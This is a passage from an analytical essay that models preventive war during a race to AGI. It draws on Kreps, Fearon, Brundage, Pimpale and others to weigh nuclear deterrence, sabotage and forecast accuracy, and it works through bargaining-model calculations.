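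The September estimate also forecast, fairly accurately, a shift against the United States, with the Soviet ICBM force growing several times over in less than two years. Such a forecast might tempt a declining state to attack, yet Kennedy did not. One likely reason is that a successful strike on the ICBMs would still have left the Soviet Union with bombers, submarines and, by the same estimate, 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. In the model's terms, the power shift was real but the cost of war was too high.

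### When the frightening reading is correct

Satellite photographs calmed Washington because they showed fewer launchers than it had feared. Had they shown 200, they would have confirmed its fears. Kreps treats the danger before AGI as one of misreading, and her remedy is a good one for that problem. It does little for the commitment problem, in which the declining state may have read the situation correctly. A shared simulation would only show that state its rival's future demands in more detail.

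The simulation might also reveal a compromise that both governments preferred to war, but Kreps does not explain how a state about to become much stronger could commit to it. A RAND model of the AI race suggests that states will have reason to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of AGI's global risks. Kreps's proposals could supply some of that knowledge, but states that agreed about the danger would still have to design a way to coordinate.

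Visibility could prevent a well-founded fear of a rising state by changing what that state chooses to do. In a model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, for instance, a state avoids a military build-up because its rival would see it and attack to stop it.

The rising state may prefer to hide its progress, though. Kreps concedes that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. She thinks China might decide that secrecy would help it in a crisis. But she argues that states can open up in small, verifiable steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

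The Soviet Union had a different reason for secrecy, because a state that is behind can gain from being overrated. The CIA observed in its June 1961 estimate that Soviet leaders had begun to exploit their ICBMs politically before they had any ready to use. The United States learned the truth only by photographing Soviet territory without permission. Governments might watch AI programmes in a similar way, and Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use. But a photograph of a data centre reveals much less than one of a launch pad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote the next chapter of the collection, points out that outsiders may not know who controls a data centre, what it is running, or how good the algorithms are.

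### Whether speed makes things clearer

Brundage is mainly concerned with the danger of moving fast. His chapter *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster* argues that competition makes companies and countries neglect safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Companies that once spent many months testing a model before release now often give outside testers days or weeks. He expects the consequences to become more serious as armed forces adopt AI.

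He also thinks rapid change makes a preventive strike more likely, though he calls such a strike preemptive. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the theory of deterrence, talk to each other and agree on precautions, but he argues that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

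The missile gap supports his point. Nearly four years passed between the first large overestimate and its correction, and the satellites took two and a half years to get from presidential approval to their first full success. If the feared Soviet advantage had been a year away, the photographs would have come too late.

Brundage wants visibility as much as Kreps does. He proposes common safety standards, independent audits and a system for tracking how the largest computing clusters are used. The two chapters disagree about whether racing would make progress easier to see. A country can race in secret, as the Soviet Union tried to appear to do, and it can also develop AI slowly in the open. Kreps's argument for clarity does not depend on her argument for speed, except that a faster race would shorten the ambiguous period and leave less time for something to go wrong.

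How much time that period has left depends on when AGI arrives, which forecasters still dispute. Counting from 2025, Kreps's assumption puts AGI between 2040 and 2055. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) found a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Both dates fall within Kreps's window, though the forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system, about eight years before Kreps's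 window opens.

If Kreps is right about the date, governments have time to build ways to monitor each other, and shortening a long period of ambiguity might be worth some risk. If the Metaculus forecast is closer, that period is already short. Racing would then shorten it by only a few years and use up time that governments need to develop common tests and ways to check them.

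## The case that an accurate forecast would show too small a shift to fight over

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained preventive war as a commitment problem, thinks AGI will not let one nuclear power dominate another. He makes the argument in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" loosely, for everything from today's language models to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend much on which of them arrives or when. If he is right, an accurate forecast could include astonishing technology and still show only a small shift in power, and people who fear a confident forecast are mistaken about its likely content.

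### What nuclear weapons already guarantee

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so the size of each side's army and economy matters much less than it used to. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, whereas it would otherwise need a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined major power. The United States has had no noticeable success in coercing it to stop its weapons programme. Fearon thinks that if AGI made one country vastly richer than a nuclear-armed rival, the rival would be about as hard to invade as before.

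He also thinks nuclear weapons would limit coercion. He compares conventional war to wrestling, in which a stronger opponent can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can win if it cares more. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, made a similar point in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but that Russia can always threaten to raise the risk of nuclear escalation over matters it cares about enough.

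A declining state mostly fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. In the model, its share of the future fell to its new chance of winning a war. If its nuclear weapons guaranteed it a share of at least 0.4, however weak its other forces became, its share would stay above the strike threshold of 0.375 and it would have no reason to attack.

Nuclear weapons protect only the interests that a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where AI-guided targeting could help the attacker. A state could also lose trade or the loyalty of its allies without being able to make a believable nuclear threat.

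### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power

AGI could undo this if it let one side escape retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, describes three ways that could happen. A state could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), cut the communications its rival needs to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

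A splendid first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. One surviving submarine, which may carry as many as 200 warheads, would probably make the victory meaningless. Fearon points out that thousands of steps would have to go right and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. He can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

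Fearon reports a stronger claim from Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). An attacker would have to combine data from many kinds of sensors into one reliable picture of where the weapons are. Geist argues that this problem may be computationally intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computing could solve it, even with quantum computers. The defender can make it harder by adding decoys. Fearon's weaker claim is enough for deterrence, though, because an attacker needs to be confident of success beforehand.

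Horowitz (2026) is less certain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he sets out arguments on both sides and says that researchers do not yet have the evidence to settle the matter. Drones and AI could help follow mobile launchers, but the attacker would also have to pass on each launcher's position and hit it before it moved. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

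Winter-Levy says that at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so finding its submarines would not have been enough to disarm it.

A threatened state would also respond. It could play recordings of submarines underwater to mislead its rival, or keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea. Some other responses Fearon lists are frightening, such as smuggling small nuclear devices into the rival's territory in advance. He concedes that trying to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive.

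### How the cost of war changes the threshold

Fearon's argument also applies to the rising state. If AGI won't enable the rising state to disarm its rival later, the declining state surely can't disarm the rising state now. Any war the declining state starts could end in nuclear retaliation, which raises $c$, the cost of war in the model.

With the earlier values, $F = 4$ and $p_1 = 0.6$, the formula for the strike threshold becomes

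$$p_2^* = \frac{2 - c}{4}.$$

| Cost of war ($c$) | Strike threshold | Concession needed today if the share will fall to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | below 0 | 0.1 |

The rising state still has only one unit to concede today. When war costs 2 units, fighting is worth 1 unit to the declining state ($5 \times 0.6 - 2$). The rising state can match that by conceding all of today's unit, even if the declining state gets nothing afterward. The declining state therefore does not strike, however large the predicted fall and however certain both states are of it.

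A cost of 2 is 40 percent of everything the two states will ever divide. If they cared more about the future, so that $F$ were 10, the threshold would reach zero only when war cost 5.6, or about half of everything. A war that destroyed several large cities might well cost more than that, but a conventional war might not.

A leader would also consider the chance of retaliation. Suppose the attack itself costs 0.5, nuclear retaliation would cost another 10, and the declining state's share will fall to 0.1. War is then worthwhile only if its expected cost is below 1.6, so the chance of retaliation has to be below 11 percent. If retaliation would cost 50, the chance has to be below about 2 percent. Few leaders could be that sure a nuclear-armed state would not strike back. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear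 weapons are, and to consider whether he would simply believe it.

The result depends on the worst possible peace being worth zero. A government that expected its rival to destroy it might value peace below zero and attack even at a cost of 2. Fearon would answer that a rival can't safely try to destroy a state that can still retaliate.

### Why nobody could check forecasts of war

Fearon doubts that AI could forecast wars well, or that anyone could tell if it did. He thinks even AGI will be unable to predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because that depends on too many small interactions. A general could also choose where to attack by tossing a coin in private, and no machine could predict the result.

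AGI might still offer a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that a blockade would succeed. Weather forecasters can test their probabilities because they make thousands of forecasts and see what happens. Nobody has data like that on wars between nuclear powers, so forecasters would have to rely on simulations full of simplifying assumptions. Fearon thinks it would be very difficult to tell whether AGI had improved these simulations or made them highly misleading.

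This weakens Kreps's hope that shared simulators would help diplomats avoid war. The two governments might agree on the odds and still be wrong. A forecast of AI progress is easier to check, because people can compare it with test results as they come in.

Nobody can test Fearon's own prediction that deterrence will survive, either. His case rests on physics and on the number of things that would have to go right for an attacker. Doubt hinders an attacker more than a defender, because the attacker needs to be nearly certain before acting, while the defender needs only a reasonable chance of being able to retaliate.

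But doubt can also frighten the defender. Horowitz thinks AI's effect on nuclear stability depends mainly on how confident states are that they could retaliate after an attack. A state that lost this confidence might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. It might also hand more of its early warning or launch decisions to machines, which would make an accidental war more likely.

### Why AGI might not bring quick victories

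AGI might change the balance of power by helping armies win conventional battles, as well as by enabling an attack on a rival's nuclear forces. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would make better and faster decisions than people, but he thinks analysts exaggerate how much either advantage would help in battle.

Better decisions help less in war than in most activities, because a capable enemy learns to be unpredictable. Germany conquered France in 1940, but the French and British commanders might have encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might identify the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. AGI also could not enable an army to break through a well-prepared defence without heavy losses.

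Speed would bring larger gains, for instance through drone swarms, and Weisiger expects armies without AI to fall further behind. But in Ukraine, each side has quickly found ways to counter the other's new weapons, such as jamming drones or hanging nets. An army would lose AI-controlled weapons constantly and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. Fearon, like Mazarr, expects delays between a clever design and a working weapon, and adds that armies also have to agree on procedures.

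If military power shifted over several years because of such delays, the rising state could make a series of acceptable concessions. It might also gain less than it hoped from winning battles. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq.

### The case that AI could undermine retaliation

Others expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, and Pimpale (2026) makes the strongest recent case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, so a country with a large lead in AI could afford several enormous projects at once.

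Radar satellites could look for the wakes of submarines, and satellites with lasers could find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived an attack. More precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a strike to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral objection to it.

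Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to neutralise it. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defence loses the spending race. If AI reduces the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defence wins.

That example depends on a hundredfold fall in the cost of interceptors. The tenfold fall he predicts would only bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile, though a country that AI had made much richer might still win a race in which the two cost the same.

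Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is also incomplete. It comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending and overheads another 21 to 22 percent. He thinks most of this is intellectual work that AI could do. But even if AI did all of it for free, total costs would fall only to roughly a third to a half of what they were. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by at least two thirds. He thinks much of the production cost could fall, since testing and engineering make up a large part of the price of components, and he expects larger savings on military equipment than on commercial rockets.

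Even cheap interceptors would not stop weapons that do not arrive by missile, such as Poseidon, the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing. So Pimpale's projects would have to overcome responses he mostly doesn't discuss, and do so before a rival had time to adopt those responses.

Fearon's argument is probably weakest on timing. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that past progress was slow enough for states to protect their ability to retaliate, but argues that superintelligence could put one country years or decades ahead in military research. Lalwani agrees that very rapid progress in AI could change her conclusions. The delays Fearon describes would help his argument, because a country with a brilliant interceptor design would still need to launch tens of thousands of interceptors where its rival could see them.

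If Pimpale is right, an accurate forecast would be alarming. He advises a state that is falling behind in AI to act early, for example by sabotaging its rival's training runs, because it can do little once the gap is large. But an open attack on the leader would still risk nuclear retaliation, so in the years before the leader's defences were ready, the damage from a war would still be a reason not to start one.

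### Why sabotage may escape the argument

The damage a war would do deters a state only from actions that might lead to war. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks there must be some level below which sabotage would carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody knows in advance what that level is. He also warns that making an attack unlikely to succeed does little good if the attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying.

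In the earlier example, the declining state gained 0.4 units by delaying its fall by one period. A cyberattack with a 10 percent chance of causing that delay is worth 0.04 units. If the attack uses up 0.02 units, it is worth trying.

Deniability also lets a saboteur accept what its rival offers for peace and continue the sabotage in secret, whereas an open attacker would forfeit the offer. This makes it harder for the rising state to secure restraint by offering concessions.

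A small risk of exposure can make an attack no longer worthwhile. If there is a 2 percent chance that the attack leads to a war in which the attacker loses 2 units, the expected loss rises by 0.04, which is enough to outweigh the gain. Mueller therefore thinks a country should improve its ability to trace attacks. He adds that attacks small enough to hide will often do limited damage. But a state could try many of them, and a small conflict can grow into a large one.

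### When leaders believe a false forecast

Mueller had already written about this with Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, July 2025). In his chapter, he writes that for AI to cause a war, it would have to give leaders a new motive to use force, for instance through fear or overconfidence, and deterrence would then have to fail. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI than in others, "unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous."

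So a false forecast could cause a needless war even if Fearon is right about the technology. Like the state in the earlier example that assumed the worst about its rival, leaders who are wrongly convinced their share will fall to 0.1 will go to war if they expect it to cost 0.5.

If they expect it to cost 2, the same mistake does not lead to war. To attack a nuclear power openly, leaders would usually have to be wrong about the cost as well, perhaps because they believed AI could find all its missiles. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a new technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. Leaders might trust an AI targeting system most before its users have discovered its faults.

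Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if leaders believe their chances have improved, because they would rarely see enough to gain. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will go first. Mueller agrees that leaders avoid risks they recognise, and that major wars are the easiest to deter because the damage they would do is clear. But he thinks such wars often begin when clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions. He cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively.

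Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead in AI to avoid exaggerating its military potential when its rival feels insecure. Weisiger likewise thinks military AI will cause political instability only if leaders believe inflated claims about its immediate effects. An accurate forecast would help if leaders believed it, but it would have to compete with more exciting ones. Mueller notes that the American government has less influence on expectations of AGI than the companies and individuals who raise them to attract investment.

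## How forecast accuracy changes the decision to strike

Governments know that forecasts are sometimes wrong. In the earlier example, a perfect forecast pushed a worried but peaceful state into war in four cases out of ten. An imperfect forecast can do more harm, because it can also start wars over power shifts that would never have happened. But it can also reassure a state that would otherwise have attacked. Its effect depends mostly on how much the state already feared a power shift.

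### Adding uncertainty to the model

The numbers are the same as before. Two states divide 1 unit today and a future worth 4, and a war is worth 2.5 units to the declining state. With probability $q$, its share of the future falls to 0.1. Otherwise it stays at 0.6. The state therefore expects a share of $0.6 - 0.5q$. The rising state can concede at most the whole of today's unit, so peace is worth at most

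$$1 + 4(0.6 - 0.5q) = 3.4 - 2q.$$

The declining state strikes if this is less than 2.5, and so whenever $q$ is above 0.45.

Now suppose that forecasters announce publicly whether the fall is coming, and that the two states bargain after hearing them. The forecasters are right with probability $a$, whatever the truth, and both governments know $a$. They warn correctly with probability $qa$ and wrongly with probability $(1-q)(1-a)$. After a warning, the chance that the fall is really coming is therefore

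$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)(1-a)}.$$

### A patient state

If both governments in each of 100 rivalries correctly put the chance of the fall at 30 percent, the fall is coming in 30 of them, but nobody knows which. Without a forecast, all 100 stay at peace, because the rising state can concede the 0.7 units its rival needs.

If the forecasters are right 60 percent of the time, they warn correctly in 18 rivalries and wrongly in 28. The chance of the fall after a warning is therefore 39 percent, which is too low to justify an attack. The forecast changes only how much the rising state has to concede to keep the peace, which is 0.88 units after a warning and 0.54 after an all-clear.

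If forecasters are right 80 percent of the time, they warn correctly in 24 rivalries and wrongly in 14. A warning now means a 63 percent chance of the fall in power, so the state that might decline attacks whenever it gets one. This causes 38 wars, 14 of them over shifts that would not have happened. Perfect forecasters would cause 30 wars, all over real shifts.

Warnings begin to cause wars at the accuracy that makes them just convincing enough:

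$$\frac{0.3a}{0.3a + 0.7(1-a)} > 0.45 \quad\text{when}\quad a > \frac{0.315}{0.48} \approx 0.66.$$

The number of wars peaks at 44 just above this accuracy, and 24 of them are mistaken. As accuracy improves further, false alarms fall by more than correct warnings rise, so there are fewer wars. A moderately accurate forecast is worse for a patient state than a perfect one or none.

Even a perfect forecast does harm here, because it stops the two states from sharing the risk. Without a forecast, the declining state accepts the average concession of 0.7, which the rising state can make. Once both know the fall is coming, the declining state requires a concession of 2.1. A deal made before the forecast could keep the concession at 0.7, provided the declining state honoured it afterwards.

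### A fearful state

Now suppose the chance of the fall is 60 percent. Peace is then worth at most 2.2 units to the declining state, so without a forecast it attacks in all 100 rivalries, including the 40 in which the fall would not have happened.

With forecasters who are right 80 percent of the time, an all-clear lowers the chance of the fall to 27 percent, and the state stays at peace. The number of wars drops from 100 to 56. Perfect forecasts would lead to slightly more wars, 60, because imperfect forecasters miss 12 of the 60 real falls and the state doesn't attack in those cases.

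| How often forecasters are right | Patient state: wars in 100 | Of these, mistaken | Fearful state: wars in 100 | Of these, mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 66% | 44 | 24 | 53 | 14 |
| 80% | 38 | 14 | 56 | 8 |
| 90% | 34 | 7 | 58 | 4 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

An all-clear starts to dissuade the fearful state from attacking when forecasters are right about 65 percent of the time. A state that begins with more fear needs more accurate forecasts. The earlier state, which assumed a 90 percent chance when the truth was 40 percent, would still put the chance at 69 percent after an all-clear from forecasters who are right 80 percent of the time, so it would attack anyway. Forecasters would have to be right about 92 percent of the time to stop it. The partial visibility that Kreps recommends might therefore do little for the governments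 that most need reassurance.

The rising state gains or loses most from changes in forecast accuracy. It offers its rival just enough to prevent war, so the declining state expects 2.5 units whatever happens. If the rising state would also lose 0.5 by fighting, each war leaves it one unit worse off. If forecasters are right 80 percent of the time, it loses 0.38 units on average when its rival is patient and gains 0.44 when its rival is fearful. It therefore has reason to keep forecasts vague when facing a patient rival and to fund good ones when facing a fearful one.

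These accuracy levels assume that war costs the declining state 0.5. If the cost is 1, the patient state ignores warnings unless forecasters are right at least about 85 percent of the time. If the cost is 1.4, they must be right about 95 percent of the time. So only a nearly perfect forecast could lead a patient nuclear power to attack openly, and few of those attacks would be mistaken.

### What other models find

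Most models of preventive war, including the one in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), treat the shift in power as certain. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) treats it as uncertain. In its model, one state has a new weapon, and its rival has some chance of acquiring it in each period. War requires a shift larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, but even a very large shift leads to war only if it is likely enough. States act on the shift they expect, so they may attack to prevent one that would never have come, or fail to attack before one that does. The forecasters' 14 false alarms could lead to the first mistake, and their missed falls to the second.

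Other researchers have studied wars that begin because a state does not know its rival's strength. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) considers a state that is unsure of its chance of winning and makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand to a rival who knows the odds. Before making the demand, the state sees one noisy signal, such as the result of a skirmish or a report from a spy. After bad news it demands less, but war can still become more likely because the rival is probably stronger, and so harder to satisfy, than the state first thought. If each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, the chance of war is 80 percent without a signal and 84 percent after bad news.

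The same formulas give a 67 percent chance of war after good news. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average is about 76 percent, which is lower than the risk without a signal. A single signal lowers the average risk unless the two sides' combined costs reach about nine tenths of the prize. Fey's result is therefore weaker than the patient state's, where a forecast raises the overall risk. As signals accumulate, the chance of war in Fey's model goes to zero, because ignorance was the only cause. By contrast, war still occurs in 30 cases out of 100 in the patient state's model, even with perfect information, because the rising state cannot commit to sharing the future.

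A closer parallel comes from *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba 2011), which studies a war in which one side is unsure about the other and power is also shifting. In simpler models, what belligerents learn about each other by fighting helps them settle. Here it can prolong the war, and a belligerent's aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong later. The belligerent learns this from fighting instead of from a forecast, but a convincing forecast would have the same effect. A forecast published during a war might therefore make it harder to end.

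### Forecasts designed to prevent war

If the quality of a forecast can raise or lower the risk of war, someone might design a forecast to minimize that risk. In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, an informed party commits in advance to a rule for turning what it learns into public reports, and its audience, knowing the rule, draws the right conclusions from each report.

For the patient state, the best design is to say nothing. For the fearful state, the forecasters should warn only when the fall is coming, and then in only 28 of those 60 cases. The other 72 rivalries get an all-clear, although the fall is coming in 32 of them. An all-clear therefore means a 44 percent chance of the fall, which is just low enough for peace. Wars drop to 28, about half as many as with a perfect forecast. The forecasters could do this without lying by publishing the 44 percent.

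Models of mediation use similar reasoning. In *Conflict prevention by Bayesian persuasion* (Hennigs 2021), a mediator learns about each side's military strength and commits to sharing what it learns with the other side, which can lower the chance of war. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani 2009) finds that a mediator does better than direct talks by being imprecise, especially by never making a state certain that its opponent is weak. Both models are about hidden strength rather than future power, so they support deliberately vague reports in general more than the particular design above.

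The forecasters would have trouble keeping to their rule, because once they saw a fall coming, they could prevent a war by giving an all-clear anyway. But if they always did this, the fearful state would learn nothing from an all-clear and would attack. Rai and Shekhar (2025), in *Cheap talk with multiple senders and receivers*, find a similar problem in a model of ethnic conflict. In their model, conflict is inevitable without new information, and an informed person who is known to want peace still can't prevent it with private messages that require no sacrifice to send. Hennigs (2019), in an earlier summary of the mediation work, notes that the parties will not change their behaviour if they cannot believe the mediator.

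Being able to commit to a rule does not always prevent war, either. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) examines a state that decides in advance how it would show its resolve, for example by spending money visibly. The commitment makes the signal cheaper but leaves the chance of war unchanged, because the rival learns the state's true resolve with or without it. The design above works only because it hides some of the truth. That would be difficult with AI, because many forecasters publish their work and governments also have spies. The designers would also need to know the exact level of fear at which the declining state attacks.

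### Testing the assumptions

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed falls from false alarms. When a state is patient, forecasters who warn too easily can cause more wars than forecasters who miss most real falls. Suppose forecasters warn of 80 percent of real falls but also raise false alarms in 40 percent of the other rivalries. A warning is then just enough to convince the patient state to strike, and there are 52 wars. More cautious forecasters, who catch only 40 percent of real falls and raise false alarms in 10 percent of the other rivalries, would cause 19.

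The calculation also assumes that both governments know how accurate the forecasters are, but nobody has a long record of forecasts about AI and national power from which to estimate this. If the patient state thinks the forecasters are right 80 percent of the time when the true figure is 60 percent, it fights 46 wars, 28 of them mistaken. It fights fewer wars at any accuracy it judges correctly. The forecasters may also have motives of their own. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* shows that a hawkish extremist can make conflict more likely with a public message, if each side's hostility gives the other more reason to be hostile.

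In the model, forecasting does not change the chance of the fall. But a rival that knows it is being watched may behave differently, and then accuracy can have the opposite effect. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), a weak state chooses whether to build a bomb while a stronger enemy spies on it. In the paper's worked example, the spying is right 80 percent of the time, and the enemy attacks with a probability of 73 percent. If the weak state has no bomb but refuses inspection, and the spies correctly report that there is no bomb, the enemy still attacks 37.5 percent of the time, partly because trusting such reports would encourage the weak state to build.

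With the same payoffs and intelligence that is right 90 percent of the time, the model gives an attack probability of about 18 percent. The weak state seldom builds a bomb because it would probably be caught. Better intelligence makes both sides better off in this model, though *Attacking a nuclear facility* (Ma and Biran, 2023) shows that the weak state may not benefit if only its enemy knows how accurate the intelligence is.

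The declining state in the model cares only about its average payoff. War gives it a 60 percent chance of gaining 4.5 units and a 40 percent chance of losing 0.5. Peace can give it 1.4 for certain, even if the fall is coming. A cautious government that preferred the certain 1.4 would never strike, however good the forecast. But people often gamble to avoid a certain loss when they would not gamble for an equal gain, and leaders who see their country's decline as a loss may do the same. Bas and Coe also assume that states care only about average payoffs, so their results have the same weakness.

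The assumption that both states start with the same belief matters less than it might seem. With these numbers, the rising state would rather concede all of today's unit than fight, whatever it thinks of its own prospects, so it mainly needs to know how likely its rival thinks the fall is. If the declining state puts the chance of the fall at 30 percent but the rising state thinks its rival puts it at 10 percent, the rising state will offer 0.3 when its rival needs 0.7, and they may fight by mistake. A forecast accurate enough to replace both sides' earlier opinions would prevent that, which is the benefit Kreps has in mind.

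The result also holds when there are more than two possible outcomes. The declining state cares about its average share, so it strikes whenever that average is below 0.375. If its future share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the average is 0.4 and it stays at peace. With a perfect forecast, it would strike whenever the true share was below 0.375, so war would occur in about 44% of cases.

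Whether both sides could win the race matters more. Suppose the declining state's share has a 30 percent chance of falling to 0.1, a 30 percent chance of rising to 0.9 and a 40 percent chance of staying at 0.6. Without a forecast, neither state wants to fight. If a perfect forecast shows that the share will rise to 0.9, the rival is the one that will decline. War is worth 1.5 units to the rival and peace at most 1.4, so the rival attacks. With perfect forecasts, 60 of 100 such rivalries end in war, because either state attacks if it learns that it will decline. Two countries racing to develop AGI may be in this position, each holding off from attacking because it might win.

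Bas and Coe reach a similar conclusion about weapons that neither side yet has. War is more likely if the states expect one side to get the weapon first, or if they expect whoever gets it first to attack to protect its lead. Governments racing to AGI might also fear such an attack, since Burdette and Demelash worry most about a state defending its monopoly.

The declining state in the model must also decide at once, though a real government could often wait for more information.

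### How frightened governments are to begin with

In the blog post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney concludes that war would probably be less likely if more about AI capabilities were common knowledge, but that a country might become more worried by what it learned. Both outcomes occur in the model, where learning more can calm a fearful state or alarm a patient one.

Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but a reader who commented on his post put the chance below 10 percent and expected most governments to be sceptical too. A government that agreed with Delaney, and was sure its rival would develop superintelligence alone, would be above the 45 percent threshold for a low-cost war but below the 70 percent threshold for a war that cost 1 unit.

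Bas and Coe suggest that most governments will be patient at first, because few new technologies change the balance of power much, and a government that doesn't know what is coming should expect a small shift. They think the danger of preventive war grows once governments can judge what a new weapon would do, as Israel and Egypt could with nuclear weapons by 1967. Kreps, by contrast, expects governments in doubt to assume the worst.

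Both could be right about different kinds of attack. An open war between nuclear powers would do so much harm that nearly every government would hold off without a forecast, so a forecast could only raise a risk that is already very low. Deniable sabotage would do the attacker little harm, so a government might try it over a small chance of decline. Suppose a government would sabotage its rival if it saw more than a 5 percent chance of decline, and it puts that chance at 30 percent. It would then sabotage its rival without any forecast, and an all-clear would stop it only if the forecasters were right at least 89 percent of the time. Better forecasts of AI could therefore reduce sabotage while slightly increasing the risk of war.

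Some evidence suggests that good information makes crises less likely. *A Spy in the Fold*, a University of Virginia dissertation, analyses the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for American presidents, from 1961 to 1973. It links high-grade intelligence to a fall of 7.5 to 14 percentage points in the likelihood of crisis events. But the Brief informed only one government, about many kinds of trouble and mostly about the present, whereas a forecast of AI dominance would concern the future. Tests of whether information helps end wars have had mixed results. Fey reports that one study of battles found little support, while another found preliminary evidence that less uncertainty about military strength means less conflict. He thinks we should expect mixed results if information prevents some wars and causes others.

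## How knowing the date changes the timing of a strike

A declining state that waited a year before choosing between war and peace would keep the benefits of peace for that year, and it might learn that the power shift was not coming. But its strike window might close while it waited, and it might not notice.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose missing the window would leave the declining state 4 units worse off than striking in time, and each year of peace before a strike is worth 0.3 units. If the window has a 10 percent chance of closing unnoticed each year, the expected loss from waiting a year is 0.4, more than the 0.3 gained, so the state strikes now. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is only 0.2, so the state waits. The loss and the gain are equal at 7.5 percent. If the state knows the window will stay open for five years, it can wait that long without risk and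 gain 1.5 units.

The chance of learning that the shift is not coming makes waiting more attractive. Suppose each year also brings a 10 percent chance of proof that it is not coming, and that avoiding a needless war is worth 2. Waiting a year is then worth 0.5, and the state waits even at a 10 percent risk.

Forecasters usually give a range of dates instead of a single year, and the width of the range matters. The table leaves out the chance of good news.

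| When the state thinks the window will close | When it strikes | Chance that the window closes first |
|---|---|---|
| This year, for certain | Now | None |
| In the sixth year, for certain | After five years | None |
| Equally likely in any of the next 10 years | Now | None |
| Equally likely in any of the next 20 years | After seven years | 35% |
| 5 percent chance every year, indefinitely | Never | Certain in the end |

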